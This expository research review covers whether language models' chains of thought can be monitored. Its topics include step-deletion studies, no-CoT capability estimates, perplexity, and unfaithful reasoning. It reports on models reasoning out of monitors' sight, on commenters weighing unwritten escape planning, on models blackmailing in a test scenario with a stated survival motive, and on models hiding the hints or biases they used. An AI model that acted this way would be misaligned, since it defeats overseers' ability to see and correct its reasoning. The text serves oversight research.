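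OpenAI's Astra raises the opposite concern. Its chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, although the company's chief scientist has said that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to publish how they would identify designs that allow much more unwritten reasoning, and what test results would convince them that such a design is no harder to monitor.

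## Which parts of the reasoning does the answer depend on?

A model's answer may depend on its chain of thought as a whole without depending on most of the sentences in it. Researchers test the parts of a chain by deleting or replacing single steps, or by cutting the chain short and asking for an answer. The results of both methods are hard to interpret because chains repeat themselves.

### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

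A step is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it gives the answer by itself. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn these ideas into probabilities, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Probability of sufficiency:** the chance that adding the chain would turn a wrong answer into the right one.
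- **Probability of necessity:** the chance that corrupting one step would turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** the chance that the answer is right with the original chain and wrong with the corrupted one.

The first applies to a whole chain and the other two to a single step. If the original chain always leads to the right answer, the third becomes:

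probability of necessity and sufficiency = 1 − P(right answer with the corrupted chain)

To estimate how necessary a step is, Yu and colleagues replace it and have a model rewrite everything after it several times. If 3 of 10 rewritten chains still reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.7, the fraction that fail. The rewritten steps must differ in meaning from the originals, so a low score means the model found another way to the answer.

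Other researchers simply delete a step and keep the rest, which gives misleading results when steps overlap. Suppose a small model can add 64 to a number in its head but cannot add 264 and 964 directly. It writes:

1. 264 + 900 is 1164.
2. So the running total is 1164.
3. Now add the remaining 64.

| Steps kept | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1228 |
| 2 and 3 | 1228 |
| 1 and 3 | 1228 |
| 1 and 2 | 1164 |
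| 3 only | 328 |

Removing step 1 or step 2 alone has no effect, because both supply the same running total. Removing both leaves the model to add 64 to 264. Deleting one step at a time would therefore identify only one of the three steps as necessary. If the model had also written step 3 twice, no step would appear necessary, even though the model could not have reached 1228 without the chain.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

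Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran this kind of test on 16 models and up to six tasks. They deleted each sentence in turn to measure necessity, then presented each sentence alone to measure sufficiency. Their combined score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity, is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). The table gives some of their results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for solving GSM8K maths problems.

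| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, while models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, use their steps. Their procedure does not support such a firm conclusion.

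One problem is that, for some models, the deleted sentences may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. Basu and Chakraborty asked each model to reason step by step in its reply, split the reply into sentences, and sent the sentences that remained after each deletion back with the question in a new request. Several of the models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reason in text that their developers do not fully expose. Basu and Chakraborty do not report seeing this hidden reasoning or switching it off. The sentences deleted from these models' replies were probably part of an explanation written after the real work, and the models could redo that work in the hidden text before each new answer.

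The question was also present every time, so GPT-5.4's 98.2% sufficiency on reviews may mean only that it can judge a review whichever sentence comes with it.

The figures for o4-mini are also suspicious because, given the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time. A review has only two possible labels, so random guessing would match about half the time. The most likely explanation is that most replies contained no answer that the scoring program could find, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for the reply. The scoring program did affect another result. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected how it read answers about news topics, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

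They consider redundancy, but their argument against it fails. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step can disrupt only one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4's 0.1% necessity on reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. But the inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because if a deletion breaks one, the other still produces the answer.

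A controlled experiment in the same paper is more informative. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews with either one clue to the sentiment or several conflicting clues. Necessity rose from 3% with one clue to 35% with conflicting clues for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Deleting a sentence seems to matter more when the other sentences cannot replace it.

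### Searching for a short chain that still works

Nikankin and colleagues removed many steps together. They used five open models and two sets of maths problems, and kept only chains that led to the right answer on problems the model usually failed without reasoning. They then shortened each chain in three stages:

1. Delete every sentence that states the answer or yields it alone.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of the remaining chain from which the model answers correctly in at least four of five attempts.
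3. Try removing the steps in this stretch one after another, and leave a step out for good if the model still succeeds without it.

The shortened text also had to remain fairly probable as something the model might write.

The result depends on the order in which the search tries the steps. Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders. For each order, the table shows how much of the opening stretch remained, as the range of averages across models and problem sets.

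| Order of removal | Share left |
|---|---|
| Least influential first, according to the network's gradients | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 21.8–33.4% |
| Least important first, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4–42.5% |

With the best search order, a model could usually reach the right answer from less than a third of the steps. Random order did nearly as well, and for one model on one problem set it did better. This suggests that many different small sets of steps are enough. In the running-total example, the search would keep either step 1 or step 2, depending on which it tried first. The model can therefore do without a discarded step given the steps that remain, but that step may still have had an effect. Nikankin and colleagues also found that changing a single step often had no measurable effect.

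Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor result suggests that a reader cannot easily tell which steps matter. In a separate test, Gemini sorted steps into important and removable ones with at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on the network's internal states reached about 80% or more. The labels came from the gradient-based search, and this may have favoured the probe, though Nikankin and colleagues also ran a control with other labels.

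Yu and colleagues got similar reductions by pruning the chains of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, from an average of 24 steps to 3 on GSM8K and from 50 to 11 on MATH-500. Accuracy rose on both benchmarks, but the procedure checks chains against the known answers, so the rise does not show that the model would have done better by writing less.

Chains for hard problems seemed to have fewer steps that could be pruned. Chains from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.3 on GSM8K, but only from 12.5 to 12.3 on the AIME competition problems. Part of this difference arises because the procedure prunes only chains that lead to the right answer, and only about 17% of the original AIME chains did.

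### Where models settle

Scalena and colleagues looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They repeated the early answering experiment of 2023 and also recorded the model's confidence at each point where they cut off the reasoning. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence the most.

In tests of three open reasoning models on maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, confidence usually rose in one jump rather than gradually. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Google's Gemma 4 model often settled after 13–23% of the chain's tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%.

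Before the boundary, many chains contained confident guesses that the model later abandoned. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and chains that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were a poor sign of these changes of answer, because they were about as common after the boundary as before it.

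These results depend on which questions were included. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model got right without a chain, where it may well have settled on an answer before writing anything. Including them would move the average settling point earlier. They also dropped questions where the model's confidence rose only slightly overall, so every remaining chain had to contain a large rise, though not necessarily within one sentence.

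*Reasoning Theater* found that early settling depends on difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. The first filter may also explain this disagreement, because removing the easiest questions leaves a narrower range of difficulty to compare. Discarding chains with first-token collisions removed 57% of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME 2025, so its result there rests on only about 39 chains.

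### Does the text that is left already state the answer?

Consider a longer chain for the same sum:

1. Split 964 into 900 and 64.
2. 264 + 900 = 1164.
3. 1164 + 64 = 1228.
4. Check: 1228 − 964 = 264.
5. So the answer is 1228.

If an experimenter cuts this chain after sentence 3, the model only has to copy 1228. Its confidence will probably jump there and stay high after every later cut, because the longer versions all contain 1228. Truncation partly measures whether the remaining text states the answer or leaves only one easy step to reach it. A jump at sentence 3 cannot show whether the model computed 1228 at that point or had already computed it while processing the question.

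Copying also makes checks look useless. Sentence 4 would have mattered if sentence 3 had contained a mistake, but the check found none, so removing sentence 4 doesn't change the answer. A check that overturns an answer falls before the boundary, because the model settles on its final answer only after that check. The text after the boundary will therefore consist mostly of checks that found nothing wrong. That text is safe to delete only in hindsight, because the results of the checks weren't available until the model had done them.

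Scalena and colleagues tried to test the later text without cutting it off. They raised or lowered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025 by up to 5, then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives, changes after the boundary | Answer survives, changes before it |
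|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison is uneven. The experimenters removed the later text when they changed numbers before the boundary, including any checks that might have caught the damage. The model still had an intact chain leading up to its answer when the changes came after the boundary. The 72% result also shows that the model reads the later text, since changing half the numbers there altered more than a quarter of the answers even though everything up to the boundary was intact.

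Stopping early also reduced accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the model's internal states when its answer had settled, and used it to end chains early. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Some of the loss came from the probe firing too soon.

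The beginning and end of a chain may matter more than the middle for the same reason. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the beginning, middle or end of long chains and had the model answer again. Removing the middle changed the answers least. But the beginning usually sets out the problem and the end usually states the result, so a model could depend heavily on both just because it copies from them. Deleting sentences that state the answer, as Nikankin and colleagues do in their first stage, is a useful control for this copying.

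### Are the late steps padding?

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal states at each step. They called steps where this probability hardly changed "confabulated steps", because the model seemed to keep writing after it had settled on an answer. They cut the chain at one of these steps and made the model answer, then did the same with a cut one or two steps away. The table shows how much more accurate the model was when the chain was cut at the confabulated step.

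| Task | Chains | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 points |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 points |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 400 | +4.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 161 | −0.6 points |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 points |

The last three differences could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that late steps are padding on tasks with simple answers, but that on tasks needing heavy computation, the model is still computing during those steps, so cutting them removes something it needs.

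The second half of this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The two cuts did equally well on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which could mean that both removed needed work or that neither did. Comparing each cut with the complete chain would help distinguish these possibilities.

The positive results are also weaker than they look. Li and colleagues chose the flat step in a chain where the *correct* answer had the highest probability. Cutting there should do better than cutting nearby, even if the steps after the cut are useful.

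In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the whole chain instead of truncating it, but replaced the text of one step with text from another problem's chain. Replacing a flat step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is consistent with no effect, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that the flat steps contribute little. It also shows that any single step matters little, since replacing even a random one usually didn't change the answer.

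PrOntoQA was the exception. Replacing a flat step there lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the model was using steps that had seemed not to affect its answer. In these experiments, symbolic logic provides clearer evidence than competition maths that late steps can affect the answer.

Li and colleagues also report that the logit lens and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer at only 61.9% of steps. This is weak evidence about when models settle on an answer, because the answer may appear in the lens before the text states it, or the text may mention it as one possibility before the lens shows any commitment. Across models and tasks, the agreement rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with a separate measure of early commitment.

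### What the studies agree on

Researchers find that chains of thought contain far more text than the model needs to produce its answer, whether they cut the chains short, delete sentences or replace them. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems and open models.

The chain as a whole can still have a high necessity score. Nikankin and colleagues selected problems that their models usually got wrong without reasoning, and most of the steps were still removable. Low scores for single sentences are therefore poor evidence that the model did not need the chain. A tester who finds them should delete related sentences together, including every statement of the answer, before drawing that conclusion.

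The studies do not give a consistent point at which the answer settles across models, and they do not identify a unique set of steps that produces it. When several sets of steps could each produce the answer, deleting steps cannot show which set the model used in the original run.

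## How much can current models do without written reasoning?

Researchers can also remove the chain from everything a model does instead of from a single answer. They give the model many questions, make it answer each one at once, and count how many it gets right. The result is one measure of the model's no-CoT capability:

no-CoT accuracy = average over all questions of P(correct answer | question, no chain)

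Unlike a necessity score, this shows how far the model gets without writing, but not how much a chain would add.

Another measure is the no-CoT time horizon. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. A model with a three-minute horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person three minutes.

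### Making a model answer at once

The surest way to prevent written reasoning is to prefill the start of the answer, as Greenblatt did, but some commercial interfaces don't allow this, so experimenters have to rely on instructions and settings. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model this way in September 2026. The prompt told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode", forbade planning and checking, and asked for the answer as the first token. Reasoning effort was also set to low. The interface then reported no reasoning tokens.

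Even without written reasoning beforehand, a long answer can serve as a chain of thought. A model that writes a program, for example, can store intermediate results in the code and read them back. The researchers therefore based their main estimate on 31 test sets where the answer is a single token, and treated six sets with longer answers separately.

Hidden reasoning is harder to rule out. When a company conceals its model's chain, outsiders have to rely on the company's count of reasoning tokens. They need to check that count for every answer, because a model set to "low" effort may still reason. A model may also have memorized a published problem and its answer, so it can respond correctly without a chain or any calculation.

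Some models reason in words even when told not to, and the score depends on how those answers are counted. Suppose a model does this on 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Discarding the 20 gives an accuracy of 75%, which is too high if the model wrote out its reasoning mainly on the hard questions. Marking them wrong gives 60%, the lowest the true figure could be. The highest is 80%, which assumes the model could have answered all 20 correctly without written reasoning. Reporting both 60% and 80% is safer than choosing one way to count the answers.

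### From a few minutes to perhaps half an hour

UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and they would be higher if based on the time a less practised student needs.

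*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's no-CoT time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This is similar to an earlier UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes, which the post quotes, but it covers a wider range of tasks, including science questions, code and puzzles. The post's figure for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, is 3 minutes. The post's researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

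The estimate for Astra depends heavily on an assumption, because the tasks were too easy. To find a horizon, the researchers fit a curve of this form:

ln(odds of success) = −s × ln(t ÷ h)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 test sets, and few tasks were long enough to make it fail. The fitted curve was therefore almost flat, with s at about 0.28. On such a curve, the chance of success rises only from 50% at the horizon to 65% on a task ten times shorter, so a small change in the data can change the estimated horizon greatly. The raw fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

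The researchers then added ten imaginary test sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This made the curve steeper and cut the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes. With only three imaginary sets, the estimate was roughly 40 minutes. When they instead dropped the real sets on which Astra's results no longer varied, the estimate fell to 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those are mostly the sets it does best on.

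A commenter objected that the original curve had not predicted these zeros. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail longer puzzles of the same kind. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how many such sets to add. The researchers chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had nearly mastered.

The 80% horizon, the task length at which Astra succeeds four times in five, depends much less on the imaginary tasks. It was 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them, though the second estimate still has a wide uncertainty range, from roughly 0.5 to 4.5 minutes. Either way, Astra is reliable without a chain of thought only on tasks far shorter than its headline horizon.

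The horizon also varies widely by task. It was about 24 minutes for competition maths, 28 seconds for crosswords and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. A horizon doesn't measure how long the model can think unseen, and how much planning Astra could do without writing depends on whether planning is more like competition maths or KenKen. This bears on a dispute in the comments about oversight. One commenter argued that even four minutes of unwritten planning would let a model consider escaping and choose harmless-looking steps towards it. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for ambitious plans if the monitors were good.

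### The same questions, one model later

Comparing the two models' accuracy on the same questions gives firmer evidence of the trend because it doesn't require fitting a curve. The table shows both models' accuracy without chain-of-thought reasoning on some of the test sets.

| Test set | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following links through a list | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
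| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the method, because the researchers used the "immediate-recall" prompt on Astra but a different one on GPT-5.5, and sampled one answer per question from Astra but eight from GPT-5.5. But the 64-point gain on ARC-AGI-1 seems too large for these differences to explain.

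The competition maths set is apparently almost the same as the one Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, when it got 45% right. Astra scored 77%, but it can do better in one pass, since adding filler raised its score by about 12 points.

Many of the largest gains came on tasks that look sequential. Astra made no mistakes when following links through a list, even with ten links, where each link gives the location of the next. Ten lookups can fit within a network's layers, so this result is consistent with the theoretical limit on a forward pass. Ten links is also longer than the trails of two to six facts that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used to test whether models rely on written steps. If Astra does as well on invented names, it could answer those questions without writing out any reasoning.

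### Perplexity and no-CoT capability

Developers build a chatbot by first training a base model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then training it further to act as an assistant. The standard measure of a base model is perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text that it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

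In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how each stage of a model's development affects no-CoT capability. They found that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve it. They also studied controllability, which is how far a model can control what it writes in its chain, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. A developer could therefore make chains less useful to a monitor at several stages.

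draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence on the forum LessWrong. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the assistants built from them, and calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

A link makes sense because predicting text is a no-CoT task. If a training document contains "264 + 964 = 1228", the network has a single forward pass after the equals sign to find the first token of the sum. A model that gets better at such predictions has learned to do more in one pass. Size may also contribute. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a model with more parameters does more computation per token, so it has more opportunity to think inside the network instead of in its chain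 of thought.

However, a correlation across successive models is weak evidence about the cause. Newer models usually combine better data, more parameters and more training, any of which could improve both measures. Perplexity may also fall largely because models know more about facts and style, which would help them recall answers more than calculate them.

OpenAI's perplexity figures offer a way to separate some of these effects. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the figures and proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Astra's jump in no-CoT capability belongs to this later period, as one would expect if perplexity matters. GPT-4.5 and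 GPT-5.5 would make a good test because they have similar perplexity despite their different ages. If perplexity largely determines no-CoT capability, the two should do about equally well when they have to answer at once.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, as Mowshowitz notes, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 nats on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are then 7.4 and 12.2, although neither predicts the passage better. OpenAI also changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concedes that it had little unseen text to measure on, so even its own curve may be somewhat distorted.

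### Architecture, and the limits of the proxy

draganover argues that looped transformers, which run their layers several times for each token, can raise no-CoT capability beyond what lower perplexity brings. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If draganover is right, an industry limit on perplexity would not limit what models can do without written reasoning.

According to the technology site Sify, nobody has publicly confirmed that looping also explains why Astra's chains are hard to monitor. Sify reports that the researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the connection is much weaker than some headlines suggest.

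Wang, Low and colleagues warn that a model's ability to work without chain-of-thought is an imperfect proxy for how easily it can be monitored, because a model that doesn't need its chain may still use it, and a weak model may be hard to monitor because it uses its chain poorly. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains.

OpenAI researchers measured monitorability more directly in a 2025 study of a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. They found that a small model that reasons at length can often match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model needs more compute to do so, which they call a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because they trained each model size only once, and one model in the middle was well off the trend. The result suggests that a developer can still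 keep more of the reasoning in the chain by using more compute.

### What this does to necessity scores

As no-CoT capability rises, necessity scores on a fixed set of questions fall, even if models write the same chains. The table shows how far the scores might fall between GPT-5.5 and Astra. It assumes both models give the right answer a probability of 0.99 after a chain, and uses each model's measured no-CoT accuracy as the probability without one.

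| Test set | Probability without chain | Probability difference | Normalised necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.28 → 0.92 | 0.71 → 0.07 | 0.98 → 0.78 |
| Competition maths | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.22 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| KenKen | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.96 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the chain of thought goes from nearly essential to almost optional. The probability difference falls by nine tenths, but the normalised score falls by only a fifth, because it saturates when the model is almost certain after its chain. A developer tracking only the normalised score could easily miss the change. Real questions vary more than this, so actual averages would differ.

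An overseer should take such a fall in the score seriously whatever its cause. A researcher looking for post-hoc reasoning has to be more careful, because the score may have fallen when the model became more capable, without any change in how it uses its chain. Liu and colleagues advise comparing checkpoints of the same model, but this does not remove the problem, since a model can get better at answering directly between checkpoints. Reporting no-CoT accuracy at every checkpoint would at least show when this happens.

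Replacing the questions that a new model can answer directly keeps the test sensitive but hides the trend, because every version of the test then contains only questions that need a chain. A tester can avoid this by keeping the old set for comparison and adding a harder one. Puzzles of adjustable length are convenient for the harder set. Astra can now follow ten links through a list directly, but the tester can keep adding links until accuracy without a chain drops, provided the model still succeeds with one. The tester can then compare the length at which this happens across models.

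## Does reasoning that drives the answer also explain it truthfully?

If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, its answer must depend on what it writes. The text may still give a false account of how the model got there. Dependence and truthfulness can occur separately, which allows four cases:

| | The chain describes the route to the answer | The chain misdescribes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer depends on the chain** | A sum the model cannot do in its head | A chain in a private code |
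| **The answer does not depend on it** | A correct account of a conclusion already reached | A rationalisation |

Necessity and substantivity tests can help to separate the top row from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right.

### An example of each case

Suppose a small model cannot add 264 and 964 directly, so it writes that 264 + 900 is 1164, then adds 64. The model takes 1164 from the text, so the chain is a true account of its steps, though not of what happened inside each step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits.

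Liu and colleagues' encoded organism wrote about reefs and minnows while solving a grid of 0s and 1s. Even if a model needed such a text to reach its answer, a reader who took the words literally would not learn how it got there. Someone with the codebook would read a correct account, so truthfulness depends partly on the reader.

A chain of thought can correctly explain a conclusion the model has already reached. In an example that Barez and colleagues discuss, a chain explained that √144 is 12 because 12 × 12 is 144, and deleting that step left the answer unchanged. If the model did recall that product, the step was true even though it was unnecessary.

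Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that models probably rationalise some answers even when prompts contain no planted hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models, apparently biased towards yes, answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Commercial models contradicted themselves in this way at rates of up to 13%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on.

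A rationalisation can also affect the answer. In one trigonometry problem, the prompt included a hint that the answer was 4, and the model invented a value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues wrote that the invented steps had little effect on the answer, but the 2026 version says that the model worked backwards from the hint. If so, the model may have used its own false step to reach 4, which would put the chain in the top row.

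Knowing when a model reached its answer doesn't tell us whether its chain of thought is truthful either. Li and colleagues saw models keep writing after reaching an answer, and that later text could be a correct account of how the model got there or a rationalisation.

Researchers also define "faithful" differently. Jia and colleagues require the question to influence the answer through the chain, so the coded chain would count as faithful and the √144 chain would not. Barez and colleagues also require the answer to depend on the chain, but they expect the chain to disclose every important cause as well, so neither chain would count as faithful.

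### Misleading reasons in plain English

A chain can be both influential and misleading without being in code. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening of that chain after the same question, without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times.

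The model gave the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the chain, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, hinted chains contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. The answer depended on this reasoning, but the reasoning didn't include why the model favored the hinted answer.

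Names on job applications had a similar effect. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The name changed which considerations the model raised, and some of these, such as being overqualified, changed its decision. Someone reading the reasoning would see ordinary hiring reasons and no sign of the bias.

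In the blackmail scenario, the models' stated motive was misleading. They wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but eliminating these had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Eliminating sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The chain of thought was therefore more reliable as evidence of what the models would do than of why they would do it.

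### Hints that models use without saying so

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that the model used. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

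In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned this in under 2% of cases. For example, a model asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer might follow a hint that points to fish and write a long argument for that answer without mentioning the hint.

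These results provide little evidence about chains of thought that a model needs to reach its answer. Following a hint takes almost no calculation, and Anthropic notes that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Hints planted inside the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint in the model's reasoning instead of the question. They used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with one item that nearly always appears in the answer, in this case Einstein. They inserted a sentence telling the model to leave that item out. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a plausible version said that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

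Three open models answered every request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, for a total of 45,000 answers. After the hinted answers, the researchers asked the models why the item was missing. They counted a reply as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme hint | Item still listed, plausible hint | Admitted, extreme hint | Admitted, plausible hint |
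|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Without a hint, all three models listed the expected item over 99% of the time, so the inserted text changed the answers. When asked to explain, the models often invented reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

This is nearly the reverse of the Anthropic result, in which the chain left out a cause that was in the question. Here the cause was in the chain, where any monitor could read it, but the model left it out of its later explanation. The lesson for an overseer is to read the chain rather than ask the model about it afterwards.

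The admission rates are less certain than they look. Each hint combined an order ("NO Einstein") with a reason, and in the two Qwen models both reasons worked about equally well. The order may therefore have accounted for most of the effect. If so, a model that does not cite hatred of humans is omitting a reason that did not influence its answer, although the reasons it invents are still false.

The follow-up question also seems to have been asked after every hinted answer, including those that still listed the item. Under the plausible hint, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56% of its lists. If all its admissions came from the lists that omitted the item, its true admission rate was 63% rather than 35%.

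A model can report the inserted sentence only if its earlier reasoning is still in its input when the follow-up arrives. The reasoning was still there in at least some cases, because one reply described an "emotionally charged instruction" in its private reasoning.

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal states while it generated its explanations. The states aligned more with a direction for sycophancy (a correlation of up to 0.56) than with one for dishonesty (up to 0.41). These are the highest values among the 50 requests, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens.

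### The case that need protects oversight

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would take enough planning that the model would need a chain of thought. They also expect people to be able to read that chain of thought by default, because models learned to use language from human text.

OpenAI also argues that reinforcement learning favours chains of thought that help the model reach a high-scoring answer. As long as developers do not penalise what appears in the chain, training puts little pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

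Hint experiments do not refute this argument, because a model can follow a hint without using its chain of thought as working memory. They do show the argument's limits. A model may have to write out a long plan, but it can leave out a motive or bias, which takes no steps to work out. In the blackmail scenario, a monitor would still have seen the plan.

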